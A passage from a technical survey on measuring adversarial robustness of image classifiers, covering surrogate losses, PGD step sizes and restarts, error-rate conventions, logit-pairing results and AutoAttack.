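z₂ = 0.3x₀ + 0.9x₁

The correct class is 0. The plot shows both losses for inputs with each coordinate between −1 and 1. Over that square, cross-entropy is highest at (1, −1), where the classifier is wrong, so the mismatch between the losses only appears in a smaller box. One such box contains every input within 0.3 of (−0.6, 0.4) in each coordinate. Cross-entropy is convex in the inputs here, so its maximum over the box must lie at a corner.

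| Point | z₀ | z₁ | z₂ | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (−0.6, 0.4) | 0.20 | −0.38 | 0.18 | 0.932 | −0.02 | 0, right |
| (−0.3, 0.1) | 0.02 | −0.23 | 0.00 | 1.015 | −0.02 | 0, right |
| (−0.3, 0.7) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.976 | 0.04 | 2, wrong |
| (−0.9, 0.1) | −0.10 | −0.77 | −0.18 | 0.890 | −0.08 | 0, right |
| (−0.9, 0.7) | 0.38 | −0.53 | 0.36 | 0.868 | −0.02 | 0, right |

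Cross-entropy peaks at the corner (−0.3, 0.1), where the classifier is right, even though the classifier is wrong at another corner. At the peak, classes 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 36%, 28% and 36%, with class 0, the correct class, ahead of class 2 by less than a percentage point. At the corner with the error, the probabilities are 38%, 23% and 39%. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, which is lower at the peak because both wrong classes have gained. An error requires one wrong class to overtake the correct one. This mismatch can't occur with only two classes, because all the probability the correct class loses goes to the same wrong class.

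The classifier is wrong wherever x₀ + x₁ is above zero, which is 22% of the box. PGD on cross-entropy never enters this region from outside. The slope of the loss is positive for x₀ and negative for x₁ throughout the box, so each step raises x₀ and lowers x₁, and the search ends at (−0.3, 0.1) from every starting point. A random start can land in the error region, but the search then leaves it, so the tester will notice the error only by checking the classifier's answer at every point of the search, including the first. PGD on the margin loss raises both x₀ and x₁ and reaches an error from any start.

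This also shows that the third gap can be negative. Here R₃ is 0 because a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy finds no error, while a cruder search that checks its starting point sometimes finds one.

The mismatch also occurs in a round ℓ2 ball, so it doesn't depend on the corners of a box. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar three-class example in which cross-entropy is highest where the two wrong classes have risen equally and neither has overtaken the correct one.

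Robey and colleagues prove that the margin loss closes the second gap for any classifier, linear or not. If the highest margin loss in S(x) is above zero, the point where it occurs is an error. Otherwise, ignoring ties, S(x) contains no errors. The proof assumes that someone can find the highest value, so it leaves the third gap open. That remaining gap may be why cross-entropy and the margin loss performed about equally well on most of the models that Gowal and colleagues tested.

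### Gradient traps, and how large the gaps are

Xia and colleagues noticed the surrogate problem when they attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier using PGD on cross-entropy and recorded how much the loss rose on each image. The loss usually rose more when the attack succeeded, but some failed attacks raised it at least as much as successful ones. In the ten failures with the largest rises, the probability had spread over many classes without any wrong class becoming the most probable. They call this a gradient trap. Unlike gradient masking, it leaves the gradients usable, but following them leads to an input for which the classifier's answer is unchanged.

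A trap does not prove that the attack missed an error, since there may have been none in the box. Better evidence comes from using other losses to attack five networks. There were 660 attacks on each network, one for each combination of six allowed sets, 22 surrogate losses and five sources of gradients (the network itself and four substitutes). The table gives the per-input worst-case error of the network with standard adversarial training as the list of attacks grows.

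| Attacks in the list | Error |
|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy, ℓ∞ limit | 37.7% |
| Also the same attack made on four substitute networks | 38.1% |
| Also 21 other losses | 43.5% |
| Also an ℓ1 limit | 96.5% |
| All 660, with an ℓ2 limit and small shifts of pixels | 99.1% |

The other losses added 5.4 points here and 5.1 to 6.1 points across the five networks. Some of that increase may come from the extra attempts, because the comparison does not include cross-entropy attacks repeated the same number of times. The jump to 96.5% belongs instead to the first gap, because an ℓ1 limit permits changes that the ℓ∞ limit forbids. The networks may have been as robust as claimed under the original threat model and still be easy to fool with other changes that people would hardly notice.

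### All inputs, or only those the classifier gets right

After scoring each attempt 0 or 1, the tester must choose which inputs to average over. One convention divides the number of errors by the number of all test inputs. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. The other convention, the attack success rate, leaves out inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack and reports the share of the rest that the attack turns into errors.

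The two are easy to convert. Let p be the clean error and s the success rate. Out of n inputs, the classifier gets pn wrong before any attack. The attack turns a share s of the remaining (1 − p)n into errors. Adding the two groups and dividing by n gives

total error = p + (1 − p) × s

and, in the other direction,

s = (total error − p) / (1 − p)

In the ten-input table, the clean error is 10% and the three attacks together break 6 of the other 9 inputs, which gives the 70% error found there. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) proves the same formula for the true worst-case error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) calls the second term, (1 − p) × s, the boundary error, because it comes from correctly classified inputs that lie within reach of the classifier's decision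 boundary.

For a single classifier, p is fixed, so total error rises whenever the success rate does, and someone who is only tuning an attack can use either measure. However, the two measures can rank different classifiers differently. Two hypothetical models, each tested on a thousand inputs, illustrate this.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 100 | 300 |
| Right before the attack | 900 | 700 |
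| Of these, broken by the attack | 360 | 175 |
| Clean error | 10% | 30% |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 25% |
| Total error | 46% | 47.5% |

Model B looks much better by success rate but slightly worse by total error. It classified fewer inputs correctly before the attack, and the ones it got wrong may well have been the easiest to attack. The success rate therefore measures the models on different sets of inputs.

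In tests by Xia and colleagues, standard adversarial training had a clean error of 18.2% and a total error of 37.7% under the single PGD attack, so the attack's success rate was 23.8%. A variant called instance adaptive adversarial training had a lower clean error, 12.9%, and a slightly lower total error, 37.0%, but a higher success rate, 27.7%. The difference in total error is too small to mean much, but a reader given only the success rates would have thought the variant clearly weaker.

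A classifier can reduce the attack success rate to 0% by ignoring its input. Zhang and colleagues construct a problem with two classes in which the correct label alternates over such short intervals that an attacker can always push an input across a boundary. A classifier that makes no clean errors therefore has a total error of 100%. One that always answers "positive" has a clean error of 50%, but its total error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer.

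Total error is therefore the safer figure for comparing classifiers. The success rate measures something narrower, such as how often a malware author can get a modified file past a detector that caught the original. A reader needs the clean accuracy to convert one figure into the other, and Carlini and colleagues treat its omission from an evaluation as a severe flaw.

### Attacks that repair mistakes

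The conversion formula relies on the threat model allowing the unmodified input. If the classifier is already wrong, an attacker can leave the input alone and keep the error. If a test script instead changes every input and scores only the changed version, the classifier will correctly classify some inputs it originally got wrong, and the measured error will be too low.

Robey and colleagues trained a network against FGSM, a single-step attack. By the end of training, it labelled 75.4% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 94.2% after an FGSM attack. The attack had therefore corrected at least three quarters of the network's mistakes. Scored on the attacked images alone, the network's error was 5.8%, lower than its 24.6% error on the unmodified images. Auto-PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to zero.

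Many mistakes can be repaired this way. Tao and colleagues did this deliberately, using PGD to lower cross-entropy instead of raising it. An adversarially trained network with a clean accuracy of 84.1% reached 96.9% on the altered images, so perturbations within 8/255 could correct about four in five of its mistakes. An ordinary attack raises cross-entropy and will usually repair far fewer, but even a modest number can change a ranking. If an attack repaired 20% of the mistakes of models A and B, their total errors would fall to 44% and 41.5%, and B would overtake A.

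The remedy is to run the classifier on the unmodified inputs first, record every mistake as an error, and attack only the rest, which also saves computing time. Croce and colleagues likewise run each attack only on the inputs that earlier attacks have not broken. If the error under attack is lower than the clean error, the script has skipped this step, unless the threat model forbids leaving the input unmodified, as when an attacker must place a sticker on every sign.

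### A wrong answer or a changed answer

Studies also differ on what they call an adversarial example. Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions by what they compare the classifier's answer on x′ with:

- its answer on x, so that any changed answer counts;
- the correct label of x, so that any wrong answer counts;
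- the correct label of x′, in case the alteration has changed the truth.

For inputs that the classifier gets right, a changed answer is a wrong answer, and the first two definitions give the same success rate. They differ on inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. If t is the share of those whose answer an attacker can change, then

changed-answer error = (1 − p) × s + p × t

This can't exceed the total error, and the difference is largest for classifiers with many wrong answers that don't change under attack. With t at 50% for both models, A would score 41% and B 32.5%. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "ship" never changes its answer, so it would score 0% while being wrong on nine images in ten. Counting changed answers measures stability and doesn't require labels, but it doesn't measure how often a classifier is wrong under attack.

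The third definition matters when a permitted change can alter the correct label. Diochnos and colleagues study rules such as "positive if bits 1, 5 and 8 are all on". Suppose a classifier has learned this rule perfectly, inputs are random, and the attacker may flip one bit. Half of all inputs are then one flip away from a different answer, so the first two definitions give an error of 50%. The third gives 0%, because the classifier is also right about every altered input. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the third for this reason. But *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that testers usually have no labels for altered inputs. In practice they choose a limit small enough to preserve the label and use the second definition, as all five errors here do.

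*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that someone intends the classifier to get wrong, whether or not the attempt works. If the definition required success, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%.

### Classifiers that may abstain

Some classifiers can reject an input that looks suspicious instead of labeling it. Their error is not one minus accuracy, because a rejected input is neither right nor wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts an input as an error if the classifier rejects or mislabels the unmodified version, or if some permitted change makes the classifier mislabel it. The conversion formula still works if p includes the clean inputs that the classifier rejects. If those rejections didn't count as errors, a classifier could score perfectly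 by rejecting everything. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a curve showing how clean accuracy falls as the classifier rejects more.

Assigning zero loss whenever a classifier rejects an altered input may be too lenient when the change is tiny, since harmless noise could also cause such a change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) therefore makes the loss for a rejection depend on the size of the change.

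A tester also cannot compare a score that allows rejection with an ordinary score at the same limit. Tramèr proves that a classifier that may reject inputs and has a given error at distance ε can be turned into one that always answers and has no higher error at ε/2, though running the new classifier may take an impractical amount of computation. Robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255 with rejection is therefore as strong a claim as 90% at 4/255 without it, where the best classifiers of the time reached about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr checked, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far more robust than any then known.

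## How attack settings change the measured error

A tester using PGD has to choose a step size, a number of steps, a starting point and a surrogate loss. A poor choice makes the search miss errors, so the measured error is too low. The size of the underestimate depends on the loss surface, which is the value of the surrogate loss at every point in the permitted set. Loss surfaces differ between classifiers, so the same poor choice can lower the measured error by a few percentage points on one classifier and by more than sixty on another.

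### Why a search stops short

Suppose an attacker may change only one pixel, to any value between 112 and 128. As the pixel value increases, the loss rises to a small peak at 115.5, falls until 118, and then rises again until 128. The classifier makes a mistake only when the pixel value is above 125.

A search that starts at 113 and moves in steps of 1 climbs to 116, where the slope points back down, and then alternates between 115 and 116 forever. With steps of 6, it crosses the dip to 119, then moves to 125 and finally to the edge at 128, where the classifier is wrong. A search with steps of 1 that starts at 119 is on the right slope but needs seven steps to pass 125, so a tester who allows only five will record a failure. Even with plenty of steps of 1, the search succeeds only from starts above 118, so a random start works 10 times in 16.

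Steps can also be too long. Suppose instead that the loss has a single peak at 121 and the classifier is wrong only between 120 and 122. From 113, steps of 6 lead to 119, then 125, then back to 119, jumping over the error each time. More steps won't help, because PGD's next move depends only on its current position, so a search that returns to an earlier point repeats the same loop. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes how to abandon an image once further steps can't produce an error. On several ImageNet models, this often cut the number of steps by a factor of ten without weakening the attack.

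Rajhans and Khawarev tested an intrusion detector on which PGD with short steps was weaker than FGSM. PGD became the stronger attack only with steps of 0.05 or more. Of the step sizes they tried, 0.05 was the smallest that let ten steps cover their largest ε of 0.3. They recommend setting the step size to ε divided by the number of steps. The full path is then exactly ε long, which is too short to cross the box of allowed perturbations from one side to the other, so a search from a random start may need a longer path.

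The best step size also changes with ε. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors of AI-generated images, building each attack on six detectors and testing it on a seventh. They compared step sizes of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 by how much the attack reduced the seventh detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random AI-generated image above a random real one. At ε = 8/255 (about 0.03), the best step size was 0.01, about a third of ε. Ten steps of that size reduced AUROC by 64.8%, while ten steps of 0.05, each longer than ε, reduced it by only 40.1%. At ε = 16/255, the best was 0.03, about half of ε, with a reduction of 78.7%, against 69.8% for 0.01 and 73.2% for 0.05.

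The number of steps an attack needs depends on the classifier. *Stop Walking in Circles!* reports a median of three steps for an undefended ImageNet network. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded the step at which each image was first misclassified during a 20-step attack on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Most images were misclassified at the first step if the network had no adversarial training, while an adversarially trained network misclassified some images early and others only after many steps. Cutting the attack to five steps would therefore barely change the measured error of the network without adversarial training, but it would make the adversarially trained network look more robust than it is.

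Testers still shorten attacks to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduces AutoAttack's gradient searches from 100 steps to 40 and uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images. The smaller sample makes the result noisier but does not bias it, whereas the shorter search can only lower the measured error. The paper defends the shorter search on the grounds that vulnerable images are usually misclassified within a few steps and that extra steps rarely cause errors on the others. Similarly, Eddoubi and colleagues found that tripling their ten steps changed the result by at most 4.6 points. But a tester can't assume that a new classifier will behave like the ones in these studies.

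### When the gradient disappears

A search also needs a usable direction at each step. For cross-entropy, the gradient is

∇L = Σ_{k≠y} pₖ · ∇(zₖ − z_y)

where pₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class k. As the classifier becomes more confident in the correct class y, every pₖ shrinks towards zero and the gradient shrinks with it.

PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so a tiny gradient would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits. If the correct logit leads each of nine others by 20, each wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1. The computed slope of the loss with respect to the correct logit, p_y − 1, is then zero, so the gradient no longer contains information about which changes would lower that logit. With a large enough lead,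 the other terms also round to zero, and the search has no direction to follow.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, attribute many failures of cross-entropy attacks to such rounding. They rescale the logits before computing the loss so that the gap between the two highest is always the same size. This doesn't change the predicted class, but it keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

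The largest effect in their tests was on a CIFAR-10 model trained by a method called neural level sets. Against 100-step PGD on cross-entropy, its robust accuracy was 79.1%, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.3%. Rescaling the logits and changing nothing else lowered it to 40.1%, close to the 39.8% that AutoAttack finds. The margin loss also gave 40.1%, and because that loss uses no probabilities, the result supports the rounding explanation for this model.

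Yu and colleagues tested 15 CIFAR-10 models under an ℓ∞ limit. Attacks with the margin loss found more errors than attacks with cross-entropy on 12 of the models, and fewer on the other three.

### The logit pairing experiment

Mosbach and colleagues carried out the classic experiment on attack settings in 2018. They tested three defences that Kannan and colleagues had proposed earlier that year, each of which adds a penalty on the logits during training:

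- Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two unrelated images.
- Logit squeezing penalises large logits.
- Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of an image and those of an attacked version of it.

The first two take little compute because they don't require attacking any images during training. For comparison, the group also tested undefended networks and networks with ordinary adversarial training.

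The experiments used 1,000 random test images from each of three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). The attack was tuned by searching a grid of step sizes and step counts, then adding restarts and keeping the most harmful result. On MNIST, where ε was 76.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55, and the tuned attack took 200 steps of 50, first from one start and then from 10,000. On the other two datasets, where ε was 16, the default attack took 10 steps of 2, and the tuned attack took 400 steps of 4, first from one start and then from 100.

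The table gives robust accuracy for some of the networks. The first two attack columns correspond to fixed-attack errors, and the last corresponds to a per-input worst-case error over the restarts.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Default attack | Tuned, one start | Tuned, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
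| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST, using more and larger attack steps cut the logit-squeezing network's accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and adding restarts cut it to 5.0%. The same changes cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 95.2% to 92.7%, and then to 88.0%. Restarts removed 87% of the first network's remaining accuracy and 5% of the second's.

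Plots of the loss around individual images suggest why. For the networks with logit penalties, the loss often had many local peaks where a search can get stuck. The group also recorded the final loss from each of 10,000 starts on single images, using the MNIST network with clean logit pairing. On some of these images, only certain starting points led to a loss high enough to guarantee an error. If one start in a thousand works, a hundred starts have less than a 10% chance of including one that works, while 10,000 starts almost certainly include one.

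Some networks also ranked in the wrong order under the default attack. On CIFAR-10, the network with logit squeezing appeared to be the most robust of the eight tested, but after tuning it did better than only the undefended network and the one with clean logit pairing. On Tiny ImageNet, the network with adversarial logit pairing had higher accuracy than the adversarially trained one under the default attack (31.8% vs. 25.5%) but lower accuracy under the tuned attack (3.6% vs. 16.3%). With 1,000 images, the standard error of either difference is about two points or less, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

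The Tiny ImageNet attacks targeted a random wrong class, and the order reversed in the same way when they targeted the least likely class. Unlike the other network, Kannan and colleagues' network had been fine-tuned from one trained on the full ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better. It does show that the choice of attack can determine which of two trained networks appears more robust.

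Adversarial logit pairing did better on MNIST, where a network trained with it on clean images kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, slightly more than the adversarially trained network. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether adversarial logit pairing makes networks more robust or only makes their errors harder for PGD to find.

### Why a correction cannot repair a weak attack

The tuned MNIST attack can take up to two million steps per image, against 40 for the default. Testers can't reliably replace it by running the default attack and subtracting a fixed amount from the robust accuracy, because the right amount varies between defenses. On MNIST, it is at least 65.6 points for logit squeezing and at least 7.2 for adversarial training. These are lower bounds because even the tuned attack may have missed errors.

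Any formula that always turns a higher score into a higher corrected score keeps the scores in the same order. Examples are subtracting the same number of points from each score and reducing each score by the same percentage. On Tiny ImageNet, the default attack settings put the two networks in the wrong order, so no formula of this kind could have given the right result for both.

For adversarially trained models, subtracting a fixed number of points from the robust accuracy measured with PGD often gives a result close to AutoAttack's. Yu and colleagues compared 100-step PGD on cross-entropy with published AutoAttack results for their 15 CIFAR-10 models. For 13 of them, PGD gave a robust accuracy between 1.2 and 3.4 points higher than AutoAttack. Subtracting 2.5 points would have brought all 13 within 1.3 points of the AutoAttack figure.

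But the other two models were off by 7.9 and 39.4 points. The first was trained with a method called MMA. Even with the rescaled loss, PGD was 7.3 points above AutoAttack on this model, so the choice of loss explains little of its gap. The second is the neural level sets model, which ranked first of the 15 under PGD on cross-entropy and second to last under AutoAttack. The tester would need to identify such exceptions in advance, and that requires running the stronger attack.

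A separate correction for each training method would not be enough either. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues had proposed in 2019. It penalises a network for answering differently on an image and on an attacked version of it, which makes it similar to logit pairing. Two of the networks differed only in the random seed:

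| Robust accuracy | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

PGD overstated robust accuracy by about 4 percentage points for the first network and 18 for the second, so it ranked the second higher even though the second was less robust. Plots showed that the second network also had a far more rugged loss surface.

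Such cases were common under some training settings. Li and colleagues called a network unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. With the settings in the table, 7 of 10 seeds produced unstable networks. All 10 did when the penalty weight was cut to a third of its value in the table, and none did when it was doubled. On average, accuracy under PGD was higher than under AutoAttack by 14.7 points for unstable networks and 4.3 points for the rest. Part of that difference follows from the definition, which selects networks on which PGD does badly, but the definition does not explain how often such networks occurred.

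The weak attack also did harm during training. Li and colleagues saved each network at many stages and kept the version with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD, which is common practice. This can favour a version with more errors if PGD fails to find them.

### What tuning adds

If no correction works, the tester has to tune the attack on each classifier. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues measured how much less effective attacks are without tuning in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019). They studied PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack (which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error) and their own new attacks, which start from a misclassified image and follow the decision boundary towards the original. The full version of each attack tried eight settings with five repetitions of 1,000 steps and kept the best result for each image. They then removed parts of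 this procedure.

| Change to the full procedure | Loss of attack performance |
|---|---|
| One setting instead of eight | About 4% |
| One setting, and one repetition instead of five | 15% to 19% |
| Also the same setting for every model (Carlini–Wagner) | A further 16% |
| Learning rate wrong by a factor of ten (Carlini–Wagner) | Almost 50% |

Brendel and colleagues measured performance by the model's accuracy for ℓ∞ attacks and by the median size of successful changes to the input for ℓ2 attacks, so these percentages are not points of error.

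Choosing among eight settings separately for each image added little compared with using one good setting, which is consistent with the small gap between the worst single-configuration error and the per-input error in most AutoAttack results. Repeating the attack added more, but the largest loss came from a badly chosen learning rate, which controls step size in the Carlini–Wagner attack. PGD was less sensitive but also lost a lot when the steps became very small. The new attacks lost less than 15% when their main setting was wrong by a factor of a hundred, so a tester who can't do much tuning has good reason to include an attack that needs little.

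Even a carefully tuned attack can miss errors that one with a different update rule would find. After tuning, ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of the MNIST network from Mądry's group to 60.1% at ε = 0.33, while PGD with the Adam optimiser reduced it to 53.4%. On the group's CIFAR-10 network, both reduced accuracy to 57.1%. A tester who compared them only on the CIFAR-10 network might have concluded that the update rule doesn't matter.

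### Search settings and threat-model settings

Raising ε also usually increases the measured error, because it allows the attacker to make larger changes, not because it improves the search. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* attacked a network trained with ε = 0.1 and found 73.0% robust accuracy at that limit and 8.4% at ε = 0.2, with search settings that were the same in proportion to ε. The 8.4% figure doesn't correct the 73.0% figure, because it is for an attacker with a higher limit. On Mosbach's logit-squeezing network, 5.0% does correct 70.6%, because both figures are for the same attacker.

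To tell the two cases apart, a tester can ask whether the new setting changes what the attacker may submit, what the attacker knows, or what counts as success. If it changes none of these, it is a search setting. Both results are then lower bounds on the same true worst-case error, and the higher error is the better estimate. If it changes any of them, it belongs to the threat model, and the two results answer different questions. Step size, restarts and the surrogate loss are normally search settings, while ε and the choice of norm always belong to the threat model. Some settings can be either:

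| Setting | A search setting if | Part of the threat model if |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | The tester tries several targets but counts any wrong answer | Only the target class counts as success |
| Number of steps | The attacker has a private copy of the model | The attacker must query the real system and has a limited number of queries |
| Gradients from another model | The attacker also has the real model's weights | The attacker has only the other model |

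Changing ε can also accidentally weaken the search. In tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, the best step size tripled when ε doubled. A tester who raises ε but keeps the old step size allows the attacker larger changes but searches for them less effectively, so the difference between the results at the two ε values reflects both effects.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested 16 models with 15 attacks and found that the ranking of two defences can change with either ε or the number of steps. They conclude that a single configuration can't establish which defence is better, and recommend plotting accuracy against both settings.

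Which of two networks is more accurate under attack can depend on ε, the maximum size of the change an attack may make to an input. A CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES was more accurate under attack than one with standard adversarial training at ε = 0.05, but less accurate at ε = 0.15. Both results can be correct, because one network may resist small changes better and the other large ones. A tester whose threat model sets ε at 0.05 can choose the TRADES network and ignore the result at 0.15.

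When the attacker has the model's weights and two models swap ranks between 10 steps and 100, the tester should go by the 100-step result. The 10-step result comes from a less complete search and doesn't represent any attacker of interest. Dong and colleagues argue that a model whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps is more resistant than one whose accuracy does so after 10. This makes sense for an attacker who has to query the real system, a setting in which they allowed up to 20,000 queries, but an attacker with a private copy can run 90 more steps with almost no extra effort. Dong and colleagues also gave each attack the same parameters on every model and left the effect of those parameters to later work, so their rankings may share the fault that Mosbach and colleagues found in default settings.

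Mixing up the two kinds of setting can produce a false finding. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* compares two networks using losses from PGD attacks at ε = 0.1 and robust accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. The final losses were similar, 0.388 and 0.440, but the robust accuracies differed by 60 points, so the paper concludes that the average loss PGD reaches is a poor guide to robustness. At ε = 0.1, the robust accuracies were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%.

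## Searching for the strongest configuration

A tester can't try every configuration. PGD alone has six settings, and four choices for each make 4,096 combinations. Some testers tune one attack by hand, while others run a fixed set of attacks on every classifier or leave the search to a program. The search can take minutes or days, and how much it strengthens the attack depends mostly on the kind of classifier under test.

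### Tuning by hand

In their guide to tuning PGD, Gowal and colleagues usually start with the Adam optimiser, the margin loss and a step size of 0.1, which they divide by ten halfway through the run and again after three quarters. They found Adam less sensitive to the step size than updates that use the sign of the gradient, though sign updates worked better on some networks. A more common recipe combines sign updates, the cross-entropy loss and a constant step size of about ε/10. Over a year of tests, they found it suboptimal on every dataset and model they tried. They warn that their own starting values also need tuning for each model.

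Their rule of thumb for a limited budget is to tune the optimiser, loss and step size with one start per image, then spend the remaining computing time on restarts with the best settings. On the MNIST model from the Mądry laboratory's public challenge, PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts left 89.62% accuracy before tuning and 89.03% after, with the same numbers of steps and restarts. On the laboratory's CIFAR-10 model, tuning at an equal budget made almost no difference (45.18% against 45.21%).

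The rule can pick the wrong configuration, because the best one with a single start is not always the best with many. Suppose configuration A always breaks the same half of the images and never breaks the others, while B has a 40% chance of breaking any image from each random start. With one start, A breaks 50% of the images and B breaks 40%. With ten starts, A still breaks 50%, but B breaks 99.4%. A tester with enough compute should therefore compare the best two or three configurations again with several restarts each.

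### How much restarts can add

For one input, let p be the probability that an attack from a random starting point finds an error. If the starting points are independent, r starts all fail with probability (1 − p)^r, so

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^r

The number of starts needed grows quickly as p falls.

| Chance of success from one start | Starts needed for a 95% chance of success |
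|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To predict the error on a test set, the tester has to apply the formula to each input and then average the results. Averaging p first overestimates the benefit of restarts whenever p differs between inputs, because the formula's curve flattens as p rises. Suppose p is 0.5 for half the inputs and 0 for the other half. Ten starts break almost all of the first half and none of the second, so the expected error is about 50%. Putting the mean p of 0.25 into the formula gives 94%.

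The mistake would be large on real networks too. On the MNIST network from Mądry's group, going from one start to 20 raised the error only from 6.8% to 9.6%. If every digit had a 6.8% chance of breaking on each start, the error would have risen to about 76%, so for most digits p must have been close to 0 or 1.

After r starts, one more start raises the expected error by the average of p(1 − p)^r over the inputs. An input adds most to this average if its p is about 1/(r + 1). After 100 starts, nearly all the remaining gain comes from inputs with a p of around 1%, because inputs with a much higher p have almost certainly broken already and those with a much lower p will hardly ever break. When restarts stop helping, the tester can conclude that few inputs with a p near 1/r remain, though there may still be many with a much smaller p. Even an input with p = 0 may not be safe, because p depends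 on the configuration, and an attack with a different surrogate loss could find an error from every start.

### Targeting each rival class in turn

In the earlier toy example with one numerical input and three classes, two random starts find the error at the left end of the interval only 75% of the time. This is because the margin loss depends on whichever wrong class has the score closest to the correct class's. To the right of the original input, that wrong class's score gets closer to the correct one but never exceeds it.

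Gowal and colleagues proposed MultiTargeted, a version of PGD that targets one wrong class at a time. For each wrong class t, it climbs

z_t − z_y

where y is the correct class. In the toy example, the difference for the class that can win rises steadily towards the left end, so the search finds the error from any starting point. Two runs, one for each wrong class, succeed 100% of the time. In a harder example, where fewer starting points lead to the error, two random starts with the margin loss succeed only 25% of the time, while MultiTargeted still always succeeds.

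The guarantee holds for any linear classifier if the permitted set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as norm balls do. Each difference z_t − z_y is a linear function, so it has no false peaks on a convex set where a search could get stuck. With C classes, C − 1 runs with enough steps find the highest value of every difference, and the input has an error if any of these values is above zero.

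Adversarially trained neural networks often behave almost linearly near a test image. The next table compares accuracy under tuned PGD and MultiTargeted, with the same number of gradient computations for each.

| Model | PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry's laboratory | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's laboratory | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |

On the CIFAR-10 models, adding restarts to PGD stopped helping, and MultiTargeted with a single run per class found more errors than PGD with hundreds of restarts. On the MNIST model, which is much less linear around each digit, the number of restarts mattered more than the loss, and PGD did slightly better than MultiTargeted.

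Targeting every wrong class takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, so the tester can target only the wrong classes with the highest logits. Two targets were enough for MultiTargeted to beat PGD on all three ImageNet models that Gowal and colleagues tested. One of these models had extra layers meant to remove noise. It looked more robust than a model without them under PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

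### A fixed set of attacks

The results of tuning an attack by hand depend on the tester's skill and patience. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein present AutoAttack, which they designed to remove this dependence. It runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every classifier, and the two based on Auto-PGD adjust their step size automatically.

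In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD reviews its step size, initially 2ε, after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

- fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last review raised the loss;
- the last review left the step size unchanged, and the best loss found has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search continues from the best point found so far. With ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the steps start at 16 and can shrink to 1/16. The long early steps cross dips in the loss, and the short later ones can reach a narrow peak, so the tester doesn't have to choose between long and short steps.

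The basic form of the rescaled margin loss is

(largest wrong logit − z_y) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Multiplying every logit by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so very large logits alone can't mask a classifier's gradients. AutoAttack uses a targeted version with a slightly different denominator.

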